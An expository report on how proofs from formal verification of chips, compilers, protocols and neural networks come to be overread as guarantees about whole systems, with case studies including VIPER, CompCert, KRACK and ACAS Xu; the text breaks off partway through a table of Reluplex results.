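# When a guarantee about one component is read as a guarantee about the whole system

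## What a guarantee says and how it comes to be overread

In computer science and engineering, a guarantee is a proved statement that a specific object has a specific property whenever stated assumptions hold. The object may be a program, a chip, a communication protocol, a neural network or the controller of an aircraft. Unlike testing, which checks cases one at a time, a proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including those nobody thought to try. Producing such proofs for software and hardware is called formal verification. Much of this work is now done on computers, where a proof checker rejects an argument if any step does not follow.

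A proof nearly always covers one component of a larger system. People care about the whole system, such as an aircraft with its sensors and pilots, or a messaging service with its servers, phones and users. Overreading means taking a guarantee about a component as a guarantee about the system. This can happen even when the proof is flawless, because the mistake is in what someone later writes or believes about it.

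### The form of a guarantee

Guarantees differ a great deal in subject, but nearly all of them fit one template. For all inputs x in a set X, if assumptions A hold, object C has property P:

∀x ∈ X: A ⇒ P(C, x)

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps the other programs on a machine apart. Its guarantee covers the kernel's code, and the main property is that the code behaves only as its specification allows. The seL4 page *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions. About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) must be correct, and so must the roughly 1,200 lines of boot code that bring the kernel to its starting state. The hardware must work as the model describes, and devices that write to memory without going through the processor must not overwrite the kernel. A further proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the model. Timing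 is not one of them, so the proof does not rule out an attacker learning secrets by measuring how long operations take.

Someone who shortens all this to "seL4 is safe" has dropped every term of the template. More often, people drop just one. For instance, the proofs in *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* cover encryption and hashing only for fixed sizes of input. The researchers chose sizes that exercise every branch and boundary condition, and they discuss the limit openly. But a reader who hears only that the code is verified will take X to be messages of any length. With seL4, people tend to drop A. An engineer who adds an unverified driver for a device with direct access to memory breaks an assumption, so the theorem no longer applies to that machine.

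The object of a guarantee can change without anyone noticing. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, describes HACL*, a cryptographic library whose code runs in Firefox and Linux. The proofs concern source code in a research language, F*. One compiler translates that source into C and another compiles the C into a program, so a proof about the source does not unconditionally apply to the program on a user's machine. The word "verified" can also refer to any property P. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns seL4's users that it can mean that a program never divides by zero, or that everything the program can do matches its specification.

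Some of the shortening starts with the people who did the proof. Galois, a company that does this kind of work, describes how this happens in *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, a post about an attack on the Wi-Fi handshake that broke the protocol but left its security proofs valid. According to the post, researchers know what they have proved but fear that it will not interest anyone else, so they put "grand statements" in their abstracts, such as "we have proved this protocol secure".

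Readers then widen the claim further. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees to rate one-sentence research findings. Some of the findings were generics, meaning present-tense claims without "some" or "most", like "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Laypeople took the generics to apply more broadly than most scientists did, and found them more credible. Two chatbots, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek, gave higher ratings still. The sentences came from psychology and biomedicine, so applying the result to theorems is a guess, but "this protocol is secure" has the same grammar. Peters and colleagues also cite *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), which tested ten language models, as evidence that such models replace qualified claims with generics when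 they summarise.

### Six sources of error

If the proof is correct and the system still fails, the fault must be outside the proof. Six such places account for the cases relevant to this report.

A *specification gap* exists when the property that somebody proved is not the property people wanted. For example, the padlock in a web browser meant that the connection to a site was encrypted, but people took it to mean that the site was honest. According to iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*, only 11% of participants in a 2021 Google study understood the icon correctly. Most phishing sites displayed it too, and Google eventually replaced it with a neutral symbol. The blog post *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* calls this problem the "world-spec gap", where the computer does what was specified but the specification is wrong. seL4's developers acknowledge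 that users may expect things of the kernel that the proved properties do not capture.

A *domain gap* exists when the proof holds for one set of inputs or conditions but the system is used with others. A kitchen scale certified as accurate from 10 grams to 5 kilograms may be badly off on 2 grams of yeast, even though the certificate is correct.

A *model gap* occurs when a proof is about a mathematical description that differs from the system that actually runs. For example, a route planner can find the provably shortest route on its map even though a bridge on that route is closed. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) gives an example from machine learning. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so an analysis of a neural network that treats them as exact real numbers describes a slightly different network. Whether its conclusions hold for the real network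 depends on how large the rounding errors are compared with the margin in the proof, so Hatfield-Dodds's description of such conclusions as "completely irrelevant" is too strong as a general rule.

Two electric heaters can each be safe on an extension lead when used alone but overload it when used together. This is a *composition gap*, in which people show that each part has a property on its own, but the combination lacks it.

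A *coverage gap* is cruder, because the proof never covered part of the product and so establishes nothing about that part, however good the proof is. HACL* has 245,000 lines of verified source code, but the C code generated from it includes 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. Bhargavan reports that errors in the specifications turned up twice in nine years, and that users more commonly found bugs in the connecting code. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, calls the line between proved and unproved code the verification boundary. Kobeissi found thirteen vulnerabilities in two other libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs, and places nine of them in unverified code. Bhargavan, whose company Cryspen maintains libcrux, wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, disputes this, and its *Cryspen Series* (2026) includes a post titled "We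 Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code". By either account, most of the problems were in unverified code.

The last part is the *trusted base*, the tools, compilers, runtimes and hardware that a proof assumes are correct. If one of them is faulty, a check can pass even though the program is wrong. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes an example in IronFleet, a verified system for keeping copies of data in step across several servers. Two bugs in its verification framework could make it accept incorrect programs. A verifier should be sound, meaning that it never reports "proved" for a property that is false in its own model, but here bugs in the surrounding tools broke that soundness.

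These labels overlap. In Verdi, another system that Fonseca and colleagues examined, the unverified networking code was written as if each client request would arrive whole in a single read. Networks sometimes deliver only part of a request, and when that happened the server crashed. That bug could fairly be classed under either the model of the network or the unverified code.

### When the parts add up to the whole

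Reasoning from part to whole can still be valid. Engineers working on large systems have little choice but to reason this way, because the work of checking a system in one piece can grow exponentially with its size. Since the early 1980s, computer scientists have developed a theory, called assume-guarantee reasoning, of when results about parts can be combined into results about the whole.

Its basic statement is a triple, which Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, write as ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩. Whenever component M is part of a system that satisfies A, that system also has property P. For two components the simplest rule runs:

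1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩
3. Therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁ ‖ M₂ ⟨P⟩

"True" stands for no assumption, and M₁ ‖ M₂ for the two components running together. Proving line 2 *discharges* the assumption, meaning it shows that M₂ behaves as the proof about M₁ requires. The conclusion about the whole system follows from both lines together, but without line 2 there is only a conditional statement about M₁.

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives an example in which two processes compute a greatest common divisor. The first process holds a number a and keeps subtracting b from it while a is larger. The second holds b and keeps subtracting a from it while b is larger. Suppose a programmer splits the first process's step in two, so that it reads b, stores the value, and only then subtracts. Taken alone, the new version is wrong, because if b changed between the read and the subtraction,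 the process would subtract an old value. It is correct on the assumption that b never changes while a is larger. The second process changes b only when b is larger, so the assumption holds, and the same argument applies to the second process with a and b swapped.

When the guarantees for two processes each assume the other, the reasoning looks circular, and sometimes it is. Abadi and Lamport show the difference with two processes that hold numbers c and d, both initially 0, and keep copying each other's number. If d is always 0, then c is always 0, and vice versa. Both therefore stay at 0 forever, because one process would have to change its number first, and neither can. Similarly, if d eventually equals 1, then c will too, and vice versa, but when the processes run together, both numbers stay at 0. Mutual assumptions work for "always 0" because it is a safety property, which can fail only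 at a definite instant. They don't work for "eventually equals 1", which has no such instant, even though the proof for each process is correct.

A simpler failure is to leave in place an assumption that does not hold in the real world. *Two-phase commit* is a protocol by which several databases agree either all to carry out a transaction or all to abort it. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) assumes, purely for demonstration, that no participant ever aborts. Under that assumption, it can prove that one participant, taken alone, guarantees consistency for the protocol. The theorem is true, but much of the protocol's purpose is to handle aborts, so nobody could prove line 2 for real databases.

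Joining components does not make such assumptions go away either. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) contains the general formula. For components with assumptions A and A′ and guarantees G and G′, the assumption of the combination is

(A ∧ A′) ∨ (A ∧ ¬G) ∨ (A′ ∧ ¬G′)

The surroundings must be such that both components' original assumptions hold as long as both components keep to their contracts. The surroundings don't have to provide what one component already supplies to the other, but whoever installs the combination must ensure that everything else is provided.

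The installer also may not know the surroundings in advance. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) presents two versions of a program that adds up distance travelled from a stream of GPS readings. Both are correct for the agreed input format, which has one reading per line. If the data source leaves out the line breaks, one version still gives the correct distance, but the other treats the whole stream as a single line, uses only the first reading and gives a wrong distance. The paper proposes a monitor that raises an alarm when an assumption fails during operation, but in this case it raised none, because each value it checked was legitimate.

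The same step was missing in the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, although nobody had cited a formal proof. The rocket's inertial reference system, which measures its attitude and movement, came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), engineers had identified seven variables that might cause an error when the software converted them to integers. They protected four and left three, reasoning that those were physically limited or had a wide margin. The reasoning was wrong for one of them, horizontal bias, on Ariane 5. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence the conversion failed, and both the active unit and its backup, which ran the same software, shut down. Nobody had tested the unit on the new rocket's trajectory, and the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of its requirements.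 The Board saw "a definite risk" in treating such equipment as validated on its own or by earlier use. In *Design by Contract*, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) put the cost at $500 million and blamed the reuse of a component without a stated contract.

### How much a proof can be worth

Suppose a system can fail in five independent ways, each with a 2% chance in a given year. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. A proof that completely rules out one of the five reduces this to 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%, which is still about four fifths of the original risk.

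If the source the proof removes had instead had a 10% chance of causing a failure, and the other four 1% each, the total risk would fall from 13.5% (1 − 0.90 × 0.99⁴) to 3.9%. The same kind of proof, equally rigorous, would then remove about seven tenths of the risk. Its value therefore depends on how much of the system's risk came from the part it covers, and checking the proof doesn't show this. This holds even though real sources of failure are seldom independent and their probabilities are usually unknown.

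A proof can even leave people worse off. Galois discusses a concern raised by the researchers who broke the Wi-Fi handshake, that proofs make people complacent and discourage later audits. In the first example, if the team relaxes after one source is eliminated and the other four rise from 2% to 3% each, the total becomes 11.5%, higher than the original 9.6%.

### Telling an overreading from a gap

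Every proof leaves something out, so a gap alone does not show that anyone made a mistake. Four questions help classify a case. What was proved, about which object, for which inputs and under which assumptions? Who claimed or understood more than that? What did the proof leave out? What happened as a result? If nobody claimed or understood more than was proved, the case is a gap and not an overreading, even if the system failed badly.

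The available cases are biased, because failures of verified systems attract more notice than their successes. In April 2017, Jones (2017) quoted part of the abstract of a study by Fonseca and colleagues in a post to a system safety mailing list, titled *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. The quoted lines reported 16 bugs in three verified systems, many with serious consequences. A day later, Faria (2017) replied under the same title that the extract might mislead and added what it left out. All the bugs were in the specifications, the tools and the code connecting the verified parts to the rest. In more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues found none in the distributed protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the same researchers also reviewed known bugs in unverified distributed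 systems and found many protocol-level errors, even in mature products.

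## Proved programs, chips and protocols, 1979 to 2018

### The dispute over program proofs

Computer scientists were already arguing about what a program proof can show when nearly all the proved programs were textbook exercises. The best-known attack on program verification was *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979). Most of their argument was about mathematics. They wrote that a proof on paper settles little by itself, because mathematicians trust a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to each other, found other proofs and used the result. They thought nobody would do any of that for a program verification, which can run to dozens of dull pages even for a tiny program, and they concluded that verification was "bound to fail".

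This forecast was about human readers, and it failed once people let machines check the proofs. The same paper says that no automatic verifier will ever return the message "VERIFIED" for a real program. Lipton (2019) reported in *A Polemical Overreach* that a colleague of the Harvard computer scientist Harry Lewis wanted to keep the paper out of a collection of classics because it went too far.

Other parts of the paper have held up much better. De Millo and colleagues argued that a programmer who received that message would know that the program was formally correct, but not how safe or dependable it was, within what limits it would work, or what would happen beyond them. They also expected trust in proofs to lead people to remove safeguards, which would make the failures that did occur worse. They called this the Titanic effect and thought they could already see it in Euclid, a programming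 language designed for verification. Its designers had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected all Euclid programs to be verified.

De Millo and colleagues disagreed most strongly with the idea that small proofs add up to large ones. Verification researchers could verify sorting routines and greatest common divisor programs, and hoped to build big systems out of such pieces. De Millo and colleagues replied that real systems aren't made of such pieces. By one estimate, more than half the code in a production system was user interfaces and error messages, and the payroll of the French national railway needed over 3,000 pay rates. Such specifications change all the time, and the critics saw no reason to think a proof would survive a change of even one line.

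In *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, a set of letters the journal printed that November, Pomerantz and Glazer (1979) were delighted with the paper. Pomerantz, who managed business computing at a services company, had learned from it not to look for formal proofs of programs. Leslie Lamport disagreed in another of the letters. He argued that a program is a mathematical object, so people can reason about it mathematically, and that someone who only tests a program is like a geometer before Euclid, checking a theorem on a few diagrams.

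In a longer letter, another verification researcher conceded some points. The researcher distinguished whether a program meets its specification from whether the specification is what the users wanted. Only the first can be proved, and in practice there are usually more mistakes of the second kind. A verified program might still post a customer a cheque for $0.00 because nobody had told it not to. The researcher added that the field had once thought otherwise but had abandoned that view at least two years earlier.

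The letter does, however, properly answer the question of how small proofs add up. Suppose a program consists of a main part and n subroutines. Each subroutine has an entry condition, which must hold when it starts, and an exit condition, which then holds when it finishes. Once the subroutines are proved, their exit conditions can be used in the proof of the main part, so the whole program takes n + 1 proofs. Changing one subroutine leaves most of the others' proofs intact. This is an early form of assume-guarantee reasoning, and the later history of verification supports it. But it works only if somebody shows that the entry condition holds at every call, and it doesn't cover code that never had an entry condition.

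Nine years later, James Fetzer, a philosopher of science, revived the argument in the same journal with *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). Fetzer wrote that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". A proof, Fetzer argued, can establish things about an algorithm, which is an abstract structure, but a program running on a machine is a physical process, and how it will behave is an empirical question. It might depend on a faulty chip or a voltage drop. One can prove that a program would behave in a certain way if the machine worked as described, but no proof can show that the machine will work as described. This objection applied whether or not anyone read the proofs.

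Ten researchers, several of them leading figures in verification, answered with a letter that called the article ill-informed, irresponsible and dangerous and accused Fetzer of distorting the purpose of verification. Their irritation is understandable, because the 1979 letter had already compared program proofs to bridge engineers' calculations, which are approximations but still make bridges safer. But Fetzer's logical point still holds, because the assumptions A in the previous section's template always include a claim about the physical world, which people can support only by observation. This matters more when someone is selling a proof without its assumptions, as somebody was by 1988.

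### The VIPER microprocessor

VIPER, the Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability, was a 32-bit microprocessor from the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a research station of the British Ministry of Defence. Its designers wanted a chip for systems in which an error could kill people, such as aircraft controls and nuclear power stations. They kept it simple, with few instructions and no interrupts, and it stopped whenever it detected an error, such as the memory taking too long to respond. In April 1988, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 25 April 1988 vol 132 c73W* (1988), a minister told Parliament that the Ministry expected to use VIPER in critical defence equipment from the early 1990s.

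The designers planned for a proof from the beginning. They described the chip at four levels, each more concrete than the one above:

1. The *top level* is a single function. Given the contents of the memory and the registers that a programmer can see, it returns their contents after one instruction.
2. The *major-state* level breaks each instruction into phases, such as fetching it from memory or doing the arithmetic.
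3. The *block model* divides the chip into units such as the instruction decoder and the arithmetic unit. It consisted partly of formulas and partly of a drawing that showed how the units were connected.
4. The *gate level* is the circuit design itself, which the manufacturers, Marconi and Plessey, produced from the block model.

If somebody proved that each level correctly implemented the one above, the proofs would chain together, and the circuit design would provably do what the top level described. That was a sound plan. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, reviewed for NASA how much of it the teams had carried out. (Their employer, a Texas company called Computational Logic, had first issued the report in 1990.)

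| Link | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top level to major state | A proof by hand at RSRE, then a machine-checked proof by Avra Cohn at Cambridge | Complete, but says nothing about whether the arithmetic is right |
| Top level to block model | Cohn derived what the block model does for each type of instruction | Unfinished, because nobody proved that the results match the top level |
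| Block model to gates | RSRE simulated the circuits on more than 6,000 input patterns | No formal proof |

The hand proof was worthless. When Cohn redid the work with a proof checker, she found that the major-state description was wrong: in one place it tested for illegal instructions by looking at the previous instruction instead of the one just fetched. She corrected the description and proved the link in about six months, using more than a million elementary steps of logic. But both levels used the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof did not cover what that unit did. The team later decided to link the top level directly to the block model, and Cohn's finished proof was then no longer part of the argument for the chip.

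The new link was much harder. Before Cohn could prove anything, she had to turn the drawing into logic, partly by guessing from the names of lines. She then worked out the block model's behaviour for every type of instruction, but time and money ran out before anyone formally compared the results with the top level. For an addition, the top level adds two numbers, gets a 34-bit result and keeps the lowest 32 bits, while the block model does the same with a 33-bit result. The two answers are fairly obviously the same, but other cases were not obvious, and the proof checker had no library of facts about bit strings to settle them.

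For the bottom link, RSRE used a method it called intelligent exhaustion. If one input of an AND gate is 0, its output is 0 whatever the other input is, so a single simulation with the other input marked "unknown" covers two cases. A few thousand carefully chosen runs of this kind can cover every possible input. This could have been a proof, but nobody showed that VIPER's patterns did cover every input. The 32-bit arithmetic unit was also too big for the method, so the engineers checked it in 4-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the whole unit. They used a different language from the one Cohn used, and the translation between the two was informal.

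Even the top-level specification had gaps. It left out chip resets and memory-access timeouts, although stopping safely was one of VIPER's selling points. It also defined addition as an operation on strings of bits without connecting it to the addition of whole numbers, so a programmer could not have used it to prove that a VIPER program added two signed numbers correctly.

Meanwhile the chip was on sale. Cohn's *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* quotes a December 1987 sales brochure from Charter Technologies, which marketed VIPER. The brochure advertised VIPER as the first processor on the market to have a mathematical specification "and a proof that the chip conforms to it". RSRE repeated the sentence on the registration form for its own VIPER conference. Cambridge Consultants claimed in an article that the gate-level design "has been proven to conform" to the specification.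 Two of RSRE's own researchers had written in an engineering journal in 1987 that formal methods had been used to prove the gate-level designs correct, so the sales staff did not invent the claim.

Paulson (2018), in *Michael John Caldwell Gordon (FRS 1994), 28 February 1948*, a memoir of the head of the Cambridge group, says that Cohn wrote her paper because such exaggerations exasperated her. She begins with a point close to Fetzer's, that a proof relates two descriptions, and nobody can prove that either one matches what it describes, whether that is the designers' intention or the physical chip. This mattered in practice for VIPER, because the errors Cohn found in the descriptions were not in the chips. The manufacturers seem to have worked from different documents, and had built the chips before she began on the block model. That was lucky, but it also meant that her proofs were only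 loosely connected to the product. Cohn's own first version of the block model had two line names swapped, and she derived plausible results from it before she noticed the mistake by chance.

Cohn advised that anyone who calls a device "verified" should name the levels that the proof connects, because "verified at the major-state level" and "verified at the gate level" are very different achievements. They should also list the behaviours that the top level leaves out and state any assumptions about normal operation. For VIPER, these included the assumption that nobody resets the chip in the middle of an instruction. Cohn guessed that abstract correctness of this kind still contributed little to the reliability of real systems, compared with factors such as staff training and the wear of parts. She stressed that this was not an expert opinion, and that she was arguing for more research on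 verification.

Brock and Hunt similarly concluded that VIPER had been verified in the engineer's ordinary sense, meaning that people had simulated it extensively and checked it informally, but that the claims of formal verification were "unfounded". They compared it with the FM8502, a processor that Hunt's own group had specified and proved in a single logic down to the gates, so they considered such a proof possible. John Kershaw, who led the VIPER project, accepted in his foreword to their report that the proof was incomplete and that, "as Fetzer and others have pointed out", nobody can strictly claim to have proved a physical device.

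These are separate objections. Fetzer's applies to every chip, and if it were the only complaint, the fault in Charter's brochure would have been little more than loose wording, as Cohn said of the phrase "the chip conforms to it". Her other complaint, that no proof reached the gate-level design at all, was a matter of fact and didn't depend on anyone's philosophy of proof. The government conflated the two. In May 1991 the MP Tam Dalyell asked the Ministry about its "premature announcements" on VIPER's reliability. The minister, Kenneth Carlisle, answered that there was "debate among theoreticians" about the sense in which VIPER was proved, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 23 May 1991 vol 191 cc610-1W* (1991). Carlisle also said that nobody had found an error in the design and that VIPER was still the best processor available for safety-critical work. Yet the Ministry was not using it in any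 safety-critical system it controlled, three years after telling Parliament that it would.

Carlisle declined to say more because of "current legal proceedings". Charter Technologies was suing the Ministry in the High Court, alleging that the Ministry had misrepresented what was proved. Charter had printed the claim in its own brochure, so on its own account it had been misled by the overreading and had also helped spread it. The following month Dalyell asked about the Ministry's dealings with Charter, and Carlisle had "nothing to add" (Hansard, *HC Deb 20 June 1991 vol 193 c327W*, 1991). Another of Dalyell's questions was about the company's liquidators (Hansard, *Charter Technologies Liquidation*). Charter had collapsed, and the case ended without a hearing, so no judge had to decide what "proof" means. MacKenzie (1991) wrote in *The fangs of the VIPER* that the affair had exposed a fundamental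 disagreement on that question.

VIPER is a clear case of overreading. Cohn had proved a link between the top two descriptions of the chip, but people who should have known better advertised a proof of the chip itself. Her proof did not cover most of what they claimed. Nobody is known to have come to harm, and the chip may well have been fine. *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021), a textbook that cites Cohn's paper, sensibly says that overlooking the limits of verification does little harm in academic work but is a serious concern once manufacturers use the word to advertise a critical system.

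### Testing software that had a proof

VIPER's proof was unfinished, but by the 2010s researchers had finished proofs of software that people could download and run. That made it possible to test how proved software behaves when someone tries hard to break it.

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France developed it with a machine-checked proof that if the source program has well-defined behaviour and CompCert produces output, the output preserves that behaviour. In 2011 the proof covered every step from a simplified form of C down to assembly code, but not the front end, which reads the programmer's file and simplifies it.

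In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert alongside the compilers most programmers use. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that avoid constructs whose meaning the C standard leaves open. Each program should therefore print the same answer whichever compiler is used, and if one compiler's answer differs from the rest, that compiler is probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

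CompCert at first generated wrong code for some programs because its unverified front end had bugs. Yang and colleagues also found that when a function needed a lot of memory, a later stage of CompCert could emit a PowerPC instruction containing a number too large for the instruction's 16-bit field. The mathematical description of the PowerPC omitted this limit, so the proof succeeded despite the error. This model gap was harmless because the next tool in the chain rejected the instruction.

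They found no mistranslations by CompCert's verified optimisation passes, although they had found bugs in the optimisation passes of every other compiler they tested. After Leroy fixed the front-end bugs, they used about six years of processor time trying to make the development version of CompCert produce wrong code, and failed. This is good evidence that the proof was worth having, since the same tool readily found bugs in compilers that had far more users and testers. Leroy had been open about which parts the proof covered, and nobody seems to have claimed more for it, so by the test in the previous section the front end was a gap in the proof's coverage rather than an overreading.

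Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2017 in the three distributed systems they examined, though more of the bugs were where the proved code meets the rest of the system. Eleven of the 16 bugs were in what they call the shim, a thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Three were in the specifications and two were in the verification tools. Besides the problem with requests that arrived in pieces, Verdi could lose data if it crashed at the wrong moment while saving a snapshot to disk. Chapar, which stores copies of data on several machines, sent its messages by a method that sometimes delivers a packet twice. Its proof assumed that this would not happen, and when it did, the copies could disagree in ways that the theorem had ruled out.

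Someone who reads only the titles in this field could easily think more was proved than actually was. *Proving Practical Distributed Systems Correct*, the 2015 paper on IronFleet, lists its assumptions, but the word "systems" in its title is broader than what was proved. Because the bugs clustered where proved code met unproved code, Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool aimed at that boundary. The tool could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically, and using it adds little work to a proof that may have taken years.

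File systems are prone to losing data if the power fails halfway through a write, and the bugs responsible are hard to find because they depend on the exact moment of the crash. FSCQ, a file system from MIT, came with a machine-checked proof that covered crashes at any moment. In 2015, MIT's news office announced it as the first file system mathematically guaranteed not to lose track of data in a crash.

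Three years later Mohan, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Crash-Consistency Bugs with Bounded Black-Box Crash Testing*, found a way to make FSCQ lose data. They generated short sequences of file operations, simulated a crash after each point at which the data should have been safe, and checked what was left. In FSCQ, a program could add data to the end of a file and call `fdatasync`, which is meant to put the file's contents safely on disk. If the machine then crashed, the added data was lost. The bug was in an optimisation in the unverified code that connected FSCQ, which runs as a Haskell program, to the operating system's C interface. The developers fixed it. The theorem about the file system's own code still held, but the bug contradicted the news office's sentence, because people who save a file depend on the connecting code too. For comparison, the same tests found ten new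 bugs in widely used Linux file systems, most of them years old.

De Millo and colleagues had said that real systems are full of glue and patches that no proof would reach, and most of these bugs were in the glue. But they were wrong to conclude that the proofs would therefore be useless. In CompCert and the three distributed systems, the testers looked hardest at the kind of code that normally breaks, and the proved parts of that code held up.

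### Two proofs and the gap between them

In those cases, the system failed because of code that had no proof. The attack on WPA2 in October 2017, by contrast, involved two parts that each had a correct proof. WPA2 was the security protocol that protected most home and office Wi-Fi networks at the time. One part establishes a secret key, and the other uses the key to encrypt traffic.

The client (a phone, say) and the access point agree on the key through the *four-way handshake*. They already share a secret derived from the Wi-Fi password.

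1. The access point sends the client a random number.
2. The client replies with a random number of its own. Both sides can now compute the same session key from the shared secret and the two numbers.
3. The access point shows that it has the key and tells the client to start using it.
4. The client acknowledges this and installs the key, which means that it begins to encrypt with it.

A 2005 proof by He, Sundararajan and colleagues showed that only the two parties to the handshake learn the key, and that each can be sure of the other's identity.

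The encryption part combines the session key k with a packet number n, often called a *nonce*, to generate a string of random-looking bits S(k, n). It then adds these bits to the message p, using the exclusive-or operation ⊕:

c = p ⊕ S(k, n)

Cryptographers had also proved this kind of encryption secure, provided that the same k and n are never used together twice. To meet this condition, the sender increases n by one with each packet. Installing a key resets n to its starting value, which is harmless if the key is new.

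Vanhoef and Piessens (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, found a way to make the client install an old one. An attacker within radio range places a relay between the two devices and blocks message 4. The access point, having heard nothing, sends message 3 again. The client accepts it, as the Wi-Fi standard said it should, and installs the same key a second time. The packet count returns to its starting value, and the client now encrypts new messages with bits that it has already used. If p and p′ are two messages encrypted with the same k and n, then

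c ⊕ c′ = p ⊕ p′

because the random-looking bits cancel out. An attacker who knows or can guess p, which is often possible because much network traffic is predictable, can compute p′ at once without ever learning the key.

Both theorems remained true. The key stayed secret and the parties were who they claimed to be, as the handshake proof had established. The encryption proof assumed that no pair of key and nonce ever repeats, so it no longer applied once a nonce had repeated. In the notation of assume-guarantee reasoning, the encryption is M₁ and its assumption is A. Somebody needed to prove that M₂, the handshake, keeps A true, but nobody had, and the claim was false. The model in the handshake proof ended when both sides had the key, and did not cover when, or how many times, a device installs it.

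This was arguably an overreading, although a mild one. The 2005 paper was titled *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*, and 802.11i is the standard that defines both the handshake and the encryption. The paper proved several protocols separately and then showed that they were safe together, but the encryption was not one of them. The handshake then went another twelve years without a known attack of this kind, which must have made the proof seem to cover more than it did.

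Since the flaw was in the standard, devices that followed it were vulnerable. Windows and Apple's iOS largely escaped the main attack because they violated the standard by ignoring a repeated message 3. The attack was most severe against Android 6. Its Wi-Fi software erased the key from memory after installing it, a precaution suggested in the standard, so on the second installation it installed a key made entirely of zeros. An attacker then knew the key and could read the traffic.

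The repair was a small change that stops a device from reinstalling a key it is already using. This prevents the attack described here, but WPA2 has other exchanges that install keys, including one for devices waking from sleep, and some combination of them might still reset the packet count. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, ruled this out for the protocol's design. They built a single model of the handshake, the other key exchanges, the encryption with its packet counts, and the moments at which devices install keys, and they let the attacker exploit a repeated nonce. Using Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks and for proofs that none exist, they found the key reinstallation attacks in the unpatched version. For the patched version, they proved that the keys stay secret and the parties authenticate each other, however many sessions run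 at once and however the attacker delays or replays the messages.

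## A verified network in an unsafe aircraft controller: ACAS Xu, 2017 to 2022

Researchers could settle the WPA2 question because one model could include both the handshake and the encryption, which were both software. A collision-avoidance system is harder to model because it includes two moving aircraft as well as software. From 2017, researchers proved many properties of the neural networks in a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system. In 2022, two researchers showed that an aircraft obeying those networks could still collide with another aircraft.

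### The networks and what Reluplex proved

ACAS Xu is meant to stop unmanned aircraft from hitting other aircraft. Once a second it takes in the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, both speeds, the time until the two are at the same height, and its previous advisory. It issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong turn left or right (3 degrees per second).

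The designers computed the best advisory for a huge number of situations in advance and stored the results in a lookup table. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, report that the original table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a thinned-out version took up 2 GB, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft are at the same altitude. Together the networks take up less than 3 MB. Each network gives every advisory a score, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

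*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier for networks like these. The networks alternate weighted sums with a function, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. If we knew whether the input to each of a network's 300 ReLUs was positive or negative, only linear equations would remain, and the standard simplex algorithm solves those quickly. But there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of positive and negative inputs. Reluplex avoids trying them all by temporarily allowing some ReLU equations to be wrong. It repairs them one at a time, and splits the problem into a positive and a negative case only when the same ReLU keeps needing repair. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs often settled all the others.

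To prove a property, Reluplex looks for an input that violates it. If no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the stated range. (The prototype used floating-point arithmetic, which Katz and colleagues acknowledged does not guarantee soundness.) They tried ten properties:

| Property | What it requires | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | For a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | True for 41, no answer for 4 |
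| φ2 | In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | True for 1, false for 35 |
| φ3 | If the intruder is close ahead and approaching, the network never outputs "clear of conflict" | 42 | True for all |
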